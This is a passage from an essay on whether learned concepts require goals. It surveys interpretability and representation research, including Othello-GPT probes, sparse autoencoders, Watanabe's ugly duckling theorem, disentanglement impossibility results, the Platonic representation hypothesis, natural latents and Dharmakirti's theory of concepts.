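The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for the black-or-white probes.

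A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so it can't reproduce this product from *m* and *t*. Ownership is also more useful than colour, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. The word "mine" comes from the researchers, and the network predicts both players' moves without playing for either.

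Nanda and colleagues could now change a disc's owner in the network's represented board by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer. The predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. But late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use more than one method.

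Garg later compared both kinds of linear probe with a floor based on who placed each disc, without accounting for any change of colour. This floor is 80% for black and white, so the colour probe, which scored 74% in this comparison, revealed nothing beyond where the players had put their discs. The ownership probe recovered 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

The main result has also held up in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello. After training on the full set of random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of 3–6%. The paper also found that the models' internal representations could be mapped closely onto one another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes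 the Othello research as evidence that a network can maintain an internal model of a changing situation, which seems fair as far as predicting moves goes.

The board was much less useful for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello positions arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few examples at a time. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that reach the same position, and often give different answers for different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (Othello-GPT's network type) scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, about the same as a network that had no earlier training on Othello. It scored 0.62 for telling different positions apart, lower than the other network's 0.84.

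The positions the network confused usually had the same legal next moves. Similarly, when Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. These networks kept the distinctions that lowered their training loss and tended to miss the rest. The board representation therefore passes the intervention test for predicting moves, but works rather badly as a concept that a network can use for other purposes.

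### Abstract features in language models

Probes only find what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the first network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It turns the activity *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*ᵢ and uses them to compute a reconstruction *x̂*. A typical loss is

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|,

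where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature, give it a name, and test the name by removing or strengthening the feature.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*. In the language models Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, they found features for grammatical number, gender and tense that many languages shared. Plural endings differ between English and Turkish, so a shared feature for plurals abstracts from the endings themselves. When they removed only the shared features, the accuracy of a classifier that identified these properties from the models' activity fell to near chance across languages. They could also use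 the features to change the grammar of translations.

Meta trained Llama-3-8B only to predict text and used human preferences to train a separate chat version. Features for grammatical number can therefore form without reward, although the people who wrote the training text had goals.

Sparse autoencoders give an incomplete picture of a network. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher informally estimated that replacing one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a language model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. If this is roughly right, the named features leave out much of what the model uses, but those that pass an intervention test are still good evidence for the concepts they represent.

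### Choosing the odd one out

Another approach compares a model's groupings with people's. Psychologists show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such judgements of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

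Researchers look for a small set of dimensions that reproduces the choices. They give each object a score on every dimension, multiply two objects' scores dimension by dimension, and add the results to get their similarity. In a made-up example with the dimensions food, drink and furniture, a tomato is (1, 0, 0), milk is (1, 1, 0), wine is (1, 1, 0) and a table is (0, 0, 1). The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1, and the table has a similarity of 0 to each of them, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, the milk and the wine have a similarity of 2, and the tomato is the odd one out.

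Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) used this task in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million choices from a version of ChatGPT and from a model that also accepts images. They recovered 66 dimensions from these choices and could interpret many of them. The objects formed groups similar to those in human judgements, and the dimensions matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. They concluded that the models' concepts share basic features with human ones but are not identical.

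This is fairly strong evidence that the models group objects as people do. The correlation with brain activity doesn't show that a model uses the same dimensions when it reasons about objects. It is also unclear how much of the result comes from prediction alone, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to predict text and then trained it further with human ratings as a reward.

The question put to a model can also supply a purpose. A prompt in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes an instruction to focus on the object and ignore the background, which settles in advance some of what counts as similar. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) avoids this by calculating an image network's choices directly from its activity, for 20 million sets of three images. A network can therefore have similarities of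 this kind without being given the task of comparing anything.

People agree with one another on only about two-thirds of these choices, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts this limit at 67.67% and finds that representations from language models fall below it.

### Planets without gravity

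In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law.

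Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different laws, and one of the formulas made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which makes no physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so a system could pass the test.

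This result counts against the idea that accurate prediction automatically produces the deepest available concepts. It is weaker evidence that the network had no concepts at all. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an ellipse, and a network can predict an ellipse without computing a force. Kepler surely had concepts, though he had no law of gravitation either. Still, the five different laws suggest that the network didn't consistently apply even a mistaken idea of force.

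*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) tested the effect of how many past positions a network can see. With 100 positions, probes found the size and direction of the ellipse in its activity. With only two, they found the gravitational force. This makes sense, because over a short time step Δ*t* the next position is approximately

*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a*Δ*t*²,

where *a* is the acceleration. The two past positions supply the first two terms, which continue the planet in a straight line, and the network has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. Two positions are too few to show the shape of the whole ellipse.

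The experiment used a simpler setup than the original, and linear probes don't show that the network could use its representation of force elsewhere. But restricting the network's input produced something closer to Newton's concept of force, without a goal or a reward. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found therefore may not be due to the lack of a goal.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

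*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can produce perfect outputs from badly organised features. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position draws the whole picture.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a different small network, and chose one or more favourites. The site then randomly altered the networks behind those favourites to make the next generation. The skull's ancestors were first symmetrical patterns and then something like a face. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues started with a randomly weighted network of equivalent structure and trained it by gradient descent until it reproduced the skull.

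The bred network represented the skull's symmetry in its early layers and had separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull matched only at the final output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect each other.

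Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In 2020, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but they say it may just have learned more special cases. They also cite an analysis of Othello-GPT that found many rules for particular squares where a human player would use one general rule.

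The skull is a rather extreme test of gradient descent, because the network had to reproduce only one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might force the network to represent their common symmetry once. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats fragmentation as one way networks fall short of an ideal, but allows that some find simple structures that apply across their whole domain. On this view, having a concept is partly a matter of degree.

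Picbreeder is relevant to the question of goals because people's preferences shaped the better-organised network. Visitors may have picked symmetrical pictures early on because people tend to find symmetry attractive. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that Picbreeder favours networks whose alterations produce varied pictures that people find compelling. A network whose pictures lost their structure whenever the site altered it would leave few descendants worth choosing.

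This gives the dependence view some support, since wanting and liking helped form useful features. But the preferences were the visitors', and the network they bred had no more of a goal, in the strict sense, than the network trained by gradient descent. The case suggests that someone's preferences can improve a system's concepts, but it doesn't show whether the system needs preferences of its own.

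It is also unclear whether the preferences made the difference, because breeding removed the fixed target as well. Kumar and colleagues give more weight to the missing target. They cite earlier work in which Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm finished pictures as targets, without people choosing, and got networks with more units and connections than the bred originals. Kumar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent might also produce better-organised features if it pursued novelty instead of a fixed target. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes keeping a training objective and adding a learned loss term that favours regular patterns like those in Picbreeder networks. If this works, a network could develop well-organised features without anyone choosing pictures during its training, though the choice of which patterns to favour would still have come from networks that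 people bred.

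## What decides which similarities count

On Picbreeder, visitors' tastes decided which patterns survived. Engineers made a similar decision for DINOv3 when they chose which crops of a picture should get the same output. In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which implies that things can't be sorted by similarity unless some properties count for more than others. If all properties count equally, the ugly duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's story, which is actually a cygnet, resembles a real duckling exactly as much as two real ducklings resemble each other. The theorem is the strongest formal argument that classification needs a value of some sort, because it assumes nothing about the psychology or construction of whoever does the classifying.

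### Three birds and eight predicates

Suppose a nest holds the only three kinds of bird there could be. Duckling A is yellow and hatched first. Duckling B is yellow and hatched later. The cygnet, C, is grey and also hatched later. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of a bird, such as "is yellow". If two predicates are true of exactly the same birds, they count as one, so a predicate amounts to a choice of birds. Each bird is either in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates:

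| Predicate | True of |
|---|---|
| neither yellow nor grey | none |
| hatched first | A |
| yellow and hatched later | B |
| grey | C |
| yellow | A, B |
| hatched first or grey | A, C |
| hatched later | B, C |
| yellow or grey | A, B, C |

The two ducklings share two predicates, "yellow" and "yellow or grey". Duckling A and the cygnet also share two, "hatched first or grey" and "yellow or grey". Duckling B and the cygnet share two as well. For every pair, two other predicates are false of both birds. The birds in each pair therefore match on four predicates and differ on four.

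The same holds for any number *n* of distinguishable birds, for which there are 2ⁿ predicates. For any two birds, there are 2ⁿ⁻² ways to include or leave out the others, and each can be combined with including both birds, neither, only the first or only the second. Every two birds therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates and both lack another 2ⁿ⁻², so they match on half of the total.

It is hard to explain by logic alone why "hatched first or grey" seems contrived. Imagine a language with a single word, "odd", for birds that hatched first or are grey, and no word for yellow. Its speakers could express "yellow" only as "not both odd and hatched later", which would seem just as contrived to them.

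In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped his theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't favour the prediction that the next one will be green. Watanabe described both the theorem and the puzzle as a relativity that comes from logic and language.

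Unequal weights break the tie between the birds. If "yellow" has a weight of 3 and every other predicate a weight of 1, the weights of the predicates that the two ducklings share add up to 4, while those for any other pair add up to 2. If "hatched later" has the weight of 3 instead, duckling B is closer to the cygnet than to the other duckling. Watanabe concluded that anyone who finds classes of similar things must already give some predicates more weight than others, and that this weighting comes from outside logic. It could come from a desire, but it could also come from the structure of an eye or from facts about how ducklings grow.

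### Ways out

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Blumson examines several ways to avoid Watanabe's result. The argument works even in finite cases, so Blumson rejects the idea that the result arises because there are infinitely many possible predicates and any two things share infinitely many of them.

A more promising reply is that only some predicates correspond to real properties. "Hatched first or grey" would then not correspond to any property. This view is hard to state. If a property is real only when something has it, "neither yellow nor grey" is removed from the list, but every pair of birds still shares two properties. If only the most specific predicates, each true of one kind of bird, correspond to real properties, then birds of different kinds never share a property, and all pairs are equally unlike.

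David Armstrong's influential version allows properties formed with "and", if something has both, but not properties formed with "or" or "not". Blumson, following John Bacon, derives an absurd consequence from it. Suppose an apple is red and round, and both properties are real. Then "red and round" is real too. But being red is logically equivalent to being red or red-and-round, which combines two real properties with "or". Armstrong's rule forbids that unless the two are the same property, so "red" must be the same property as "red and round". The same reasoning shows that "round" must be that property too. Every object would then have exactly one property, and different objects would have nothing in common.

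David Lewis looked to physics for a short list of fundamental properties, such as mass and charge. Blumson objects that ordinary things don't usually resemble one another in those respects. He doesn't claim to have refuted every theory of this type.

Blumson himself favours weights. A weighting can do anything a list of real properties can, because unreal properties can have a weight of zero. He sets the weight of a predicate at 1 − *p*, where *p* is a number from 0 to 1 that he calls its peculiarity. If *p* behaved like a probability, the *p* of "red or orange" would be the sum of the *p* of "red" and the *p* of "orange". If each colour had a *p* of 0.1, "red or orange" and "yellow or purple" would both have a *p* of 0.2 and so count equally, although red and orange things are more alike than yellow and purple ones. He therefore requires only that the *p* of the combined predicate be at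 least the sum of the separate ones, so "yellow or purple" could have a *p* of 0.6 while "red or orange" stays at 0.2.

That rule allows the right answer but doesn't determine it. Goodman thought the weights reflect what is important to someone, while Lewis thought they reflect how natural a property is, regardless of who is looking. Blumson doesn't decide between them. The theorem therefore supports the dependence view only if Goodman was right about where the weights come from.

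Biologists face this problem when they define a species. Ernst Mayr's definition groups populations that can interbreed. Another defines a species as the smallest group of organisms that share an ancestor and can be told apart from other such groups. In *The Species Problem and Its Logic*, Bartlett (2015) counts more than twenty definitions from three decades. He draws on Watanabe's theorem, among other results, to argue that no definition can be uniquely correct, because each holds only relative to a framework. What biologists want to explain may well decide which framework they use, but it doesn't affect whether two populations of finches interbreed.

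### Large and bright, or large and dim

A version of Watanabe's problem arises in machine learning. Suppose a program draws discs whose size and brightness vary independently, and a network is trained on the pictures without labels. Researchers would like the network to learn a disentangled representation, in which one number tracks size and another tracks brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled pictures are not enough to determine this representation.

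The idea is easiest to see if size *s* and brightness *b*, measured from their averages, both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new quantities:

*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2.

A disc that is large and bright has a high *u*, and one that is large and dim has a high *v*. The probability of a pair (*s*, *b*) depends only on *s*² + *b*², which equals *u*² + *v*². So *u* and *v* also follow the standard bell curve and are independent. A program could therefore start from *u* and *v*, calculate *s* and *b* from them, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies, so nothing in the pictures indicates that size and brightness are the real factors.

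If the factors follow other distributions, one can stretch each factor's scale until its values form a bell curve, mix the factors as above, and then undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues' theorem therefore covers any set of two or more independent continuous factors. Every such set has infinitely many alternatives in which each new factor depends on every old one.

Existing methods could still work in practice despite the theorem, so Locatello and colleagues tested six of them by training more than 12,000 networks. Each network compressed pictures into ten numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them, under a loss designed to encourage separate factors. They ran each method at six strengths, with 50 random starts per strength, on seven collections of pictures whose true factors they knew. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated those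 factors. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start.

They also found no reliable way to recognise a good network without labels. The settings that had scored best on one collection did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when used again on that collection with the same measure of success. On a random collection with a random measure, the figure was 54.9%, not much better than chance.

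*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, concludes only that learning separate factors requires the learner to have an inductive bias that suits the data. Real data may have structure that makes this possible.

Locatello and colleagues suggest order in time as one such structure. Suppose the discs appear in a video in which size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, while brightness is random in each frame. Size in one frame is then uncorrelated with brightness in the frame before, but the correlation between *u* in one frame and *v* in the frame before is (0.9 − 0)/2 = 0.45. A learner that favours factors which don't predict one another over time would therefore select size and brightness over *u* and *v*. Someone has to build in this inductive bias, but it isn't a desire for anything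 to do with discs.

### Relevant to what?

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a general formula for choosing an abstraction in 1999, the information bottleneck. Let *X* be the input, *T* the abstraction, and *Y* whatever the abstraction should carry information about. The best *T* is the one that minimises

*I*(*X*;*T*) − β *I*(*T*;*Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises detail, the second rewards relevant detail, and the number β sets the balance.

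Suppose half of the animals in a town are cats and half are dogs, and half of each species are grey and half brown. Let *Y* be whether an animal purrs, and let β be 2. An abstraction that keeps only the species scores 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. Keeping only the colour scores 1 − 0 = 1, keeping both scores 2 − 2 = 0, and keeping neither also scores 0. The formula selects the species because it has the lowest score. If *Y* is instead the colour of the hairs an animal sheds, the scores for species and colour swap, and the formula selects the colour.

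So the formula finds the best abstraction only after someone has chosen *Y*. If *Y* is the next frame of a video, the abstraction keeps whatever helps to predict how the scene will continue, whether or not anyone cares about it. The need to choose *Y* therefore supports the dependence view less than it might seem to, even though choosing what is relevant sounds like having a purpose.

### From a weighting to a desire

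All three results imply that a learner has to rank some distinctions above others. The dependence view also requires that only a goal or a desire can determine this ranking, but several other things can.

How the learner is built is one factor in which similarities count. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so even before training, a cat on the left and a cat on the right produce the same pattern of activity in shifted positions. The format of the input matters too. A camera records a bird's colour but not its hatching order. According to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, engineers who doubt their original features can add combinations of them, but with too many combinations a classifier fits accidents of its training examples. They therefore stay close to the original features, and someone needs a good idea of which ones to use.

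Simplicity may also decide which similarities count. Many rules fit any set of examples, and networks tend to learn simple ones, partly because engineers often penalise large weights. Simplicity alone doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle, because "grue" is simple in a language that treats it as a basic term. But a network's inputs constrain its language. A network that receives red, green and blue values can compute "yellow" from them with little calculation, but it would also need the date to compute "grue".

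Prediction can also supply a weighting. In the four-pixel example, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of image because doing so reduced its errors. The same could happen with the three birds. Yellow chicks grow up with short necks and the grey one with a long neck, while hatching order makes no difference. Because of these facts about ducks and swans, a learner that predicts how chicks will grow up will give colour a high weight.

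The measure of error still affects the result. A ball that covers 10 pixels of a 10,000-pixel frame takes up only 0.1% of the positions over which the program averages the error. Tracking the ball therefore does little to reduce a network's error, although the ball is what matters most in the picture to a tennis player. Whoever chose that error measure gave the ball a low weight, perhaps without thinking about balls at all.

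The clearest example of human influence is the choice of image transformations. Engineers train networks to match crops of the same picture, as with DINOv3, or to match a picture with a recoloured copy. In 2021, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues divided a picture's properties into content, which the transformation leaves unchanged, and style, which it changes. They proved that, under some technical conditions, a network represents all of the content and none of the style if it gives both versions of a picture the same representation and otherwise spreads its representations as widely as possible.

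The pairs of pictures supply information that Locatello and colleagues' single pictures lacked. Suppose the transformation changes a disc's brightness but not its size. A representation that stays the same under this transformation can depend on *s*, but not on *b*, *u* or *v*. The choice of transformation determines what the network treats as the same. Random changes of colour help a network to recognise cats, but would be a poor choice if it had to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

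Engineers usually choose transformations that improve scores on labelled tests, and the labels name kinds of thing that people care about, so the choice partly reflects human goals. But the world also produces many such pairs without an engineer. When a cloud dims the light on a cow, or the cow turns round, it is still a cow, and a network trained on video can learn from these changes directly. As with Picbreeder, the goals that shaped a network's concepts needn't be the network's own.

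A defender of the dependence view could reply that animals inherited their weightings from ancestors whose ways of sorting things helped them survive. That is plausible, but as with Hawkins's learning mechanism, it explains only where the weightings came from, and an animal needn't want something each time it sees two ducks as alike.

### Do different networks find the same similarities?

If the world itself favours some similarities, learners with different designs and data should come to agree on them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening in neural networks, which are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable.

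They tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision network represented the pictures, and a language model represented the captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions closest to it in the language model. The score for that item is

|*N*(picture) ∩ *N*(caption)| / 10,

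which is the share of the ten neighbours that the two lists have in common. Averaged over all items, the score would be about 0.01 by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, although most of these vision networks were trained without text. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also represented pictures more similarly to one another.

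Part of their explanation is that few representations are good enough for a thousand tasks, though many are good enough for one. Large networks are also more likely to find those few, and a bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further. If this is right, a representation that serves a great many purposes depends very little on any one of them.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At best, such a network's measure of similarity between two observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

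log [*P*(*a*,*b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

If two events each fill 10% of moments and occur together in 5%, this is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. The result is the same whether the network receives pictures or words, as long as each event has exactly one picture and one description. To illustrate this, Huh and colleagues measured how often colours occur together in photographs. The resulting arrangement of colours resembled both the one in language models and the one people perceive.

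Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. The caption "a cat on a sofa" fits countless photographs, and no photograph expresses a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues say this may limit how far networks converge. They also note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make networks converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They don't expect a system built for a single purpose to converge, since it may do better with shortcuts.

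*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of agreement between networks rise with the networks' size even when the networks have nothing in common. Representations made up of more numbers match better by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, any of which could match by chance.

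Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then measuring the agreement again. They repeated this many times and set τ to the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. The corrected score is (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. If the observed agreement were 0.5 and τ were 0.4, the corrected score would be about 0.17.

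Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities, and its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are.

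Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is very precise. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they raised the number to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. The score stayed stable only when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, whatever its size. Vision and language networks thus agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

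Koepke and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car. In a large collection, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car, and both similarities are real. Longer captions brought the networks closer only up to about 100–250 words. The researchers compare the networks to animals that live in different perceptual worlds, such as a tick that senses heat and a bat that hears echoes. The comparison supports neither side fully, because differences in input and training were enough to make the two networks weight similarities differently, although neither has an animal's needs.

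The agreement on broad categories may come from human choices. Koepke and colleagues expect some agreement because the training data from the internet overlap. People also wrote the captions on Wikipedia and chose the pictures to go with them, so two networks could agree because both learned what people find worth photographing and describing. As with the children's head cameras, ruling this out would require records that nobody selected for their interest, such as continuous seismograph readings.

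*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the agreement between trained language models to their shared architecture and shared data. It reports a CKA score of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones, so training made them less alike. The raw score therefore depends partly on architecture. The trained models may still have learned something in common, because training could have replaced an accidental similarity with a smaller but more meaningful one.

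*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider how a system uses its representations in tasks. If so, purposes might be part of what makes something a representation. On the present evidence, the broad categories are fairly robust, but nobody has separated the world's contribution to them from that of the people who described it.

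### Natural latents

A more precise way to ask whether the world supplies the weighting is to ask when two learners must have the same concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. They imagine two ideal learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

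- Mediation: once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂, so *P*(*X*₁,*X*₂|Λ) = *P*(*X*₁|Λ)*P*(*X*₂|Λ).
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone.

Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are close-up photographs of two patches of down on the same chick, which is either yellow or grey all over. Apart from colour, the patches are unrelated. The colour meets the redundancy condition because each photograph shows it, and the mediation condition because it accounts for everything the photographs have in common. "Hatched first or grey" fails redundancy because a photograph of yellow down doesn't show when the chick hatched. The colour together with the exact position of every hair in the first photograph meets mediation but fails redundancy, because the second photograph doesn't show those positions.

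By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from any latent Bob might use that meets the mediation condition. Everything the two photographs have in common, including the colour, has to go through Bob's latent.

The converse also holds. Bob could use the first photograph, *X*₁, as his latent, because once he knows it, looking at it again tells him nothing more about the second, *X*₂. If Alice's latent has to follow from any latent Bob could use, it must follow from the first photograph alone. The same argument applies to the second photograph, so only natural latents have this guarantee. The results also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas, which one can measure from any of several separated portions, and which accounts for what those portions have in common.

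Neither condition involves a use, a reward or a preference. If a hungry learner and an indifferent one predict the photographs equally well, and both explain what the photographs share, both would have the information that the chick is yellow. This is probably the best formal reply to Watanabe, because it gives a reason to prefer "yellow" to "hatched first or grey" that depends only on the statistics of the observations. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that babies have mostly picked out the possible meanings before they hear the word.

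However, the guarantee holds only if a natural latent exists, and for many sets of observations none does. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they see into *X*₁ and *X*₂. If they compare two patches of one chick, they find its colour, but if they compare two chicks from different nests in one valley, they might find a cold spring. Some divisions follow from space and time, but others could depend on a learner's interests. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge in practice, but the later studies have weakened that evidence.

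The theorem also leaves part of Locatello and colleagues' problem unsolved. Suppose every frame of a video reveals both the size and the brightness of a disc, which stay the same throughout. The pair (*s*, *b*) is a natural latent, but so is the pair (*u*, *v*), because each pair can be calculated from the other. The theorem treats them as equivalent. It determines what information two learners share, but not whether a large dim disc is more like a large bright one or a small dim one. A reward that depended only on brightness would settle that, since equally bright discs would bring the same reward.

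## How goals change the concepts a learner forms

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti, who lived around the seventh century CE, thought that all concepts group things by the purpose they serve, much as a learner rewarded for choosing bright discs would group discs by brightness. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025), he held that only particular things are real, such as this cup or the heat of this fire, and that the mind constructs general categories. In his theory, a thirsty person classes several objects as cups because she could drink from any of them, and her mind imposes a deeper similarity that the objects don't have.

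A goal can lead a learner to look for things with a particular effect, but it doesn't determine which things have that effect. In the *Pramanavarttika*, Dharmakirti gives the example of different plants that all bring down a fever, although he denies that they share a common nature. A patient looks for such plants because he wants to get well. But whether a plant reduces fever depends on the plant, so a healthy botanist could learn the same list.

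### Walking to the park

Amir and colleagues turn Dharmakirti's theory into mathematics. They call a sequence of actions and observations an experience. Each way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others, so it produces a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a preference ordering of these distributions, where *A* ≽ *B* means that *A* is at least as good as *B*. If *B* ≽ *A* also holds, the goal treats the two as equal, written *A* ~ *B*. A telic state (from the Greek *telos*, an end) is a class of distributions that the goal treats as equal. The full set of telic states for a goal *g* is

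*S*_g = Δ(*H*)/~_g,

where Δ(*H*) stands for all distributions over experiences and the slash for dividing them into such classes.

Suppose six routes lead from someone's home to a park. If she only wants to get there, all six belong to the same telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they split into routes that pass her favourite café and routes that don't. Someone who always takes the same café route and someone who tosses a coin to choose between two café routes have different distributions of experience, but both always get coffee, so for that goal the two distributions belong to the same telic state.

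Real learners can't detect tiny differences, so Amir and colleagues also allow two distributions to count as equal if the chances of getting what the agent wants differ by at most ε. If ε is 5 percentage points and three habits lead to coffee 90%, 94% and 98% of the time, the first counts as equal to the second and the second to the third, but the first doesn't count as equal to the third. The goal then no longer divides habits into separate classes, so something else has to determine where the boundaries go.

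For simplicity, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent's model of its environment is fixed, and they do not explain how the agent acquires it. The walker can therefore tell the streets, the café and the park apart before her wish for coffee divides the routes into groups. The theory describes how a goal regroups experiences that a mind can already distinguish, but leaves open whether the mind could have learned to distinguish them without a goal. It also links states to goals by definition. If experiences were grouped by what they predict instead, the groups would not have to change with the goal.

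So the support for the theory has to come from experiments. Amir and colleagues cite work on place cells in the hippocampus. Neuroscientists first thought these cells formed a stable map of an animal's surroundings, but later found that the map gives more weight to places the animal is trying to reach. This is good evidence that goals alter such maps, but it doesn't show that an animal needs a goal to form one.

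### Things to save from a burning house

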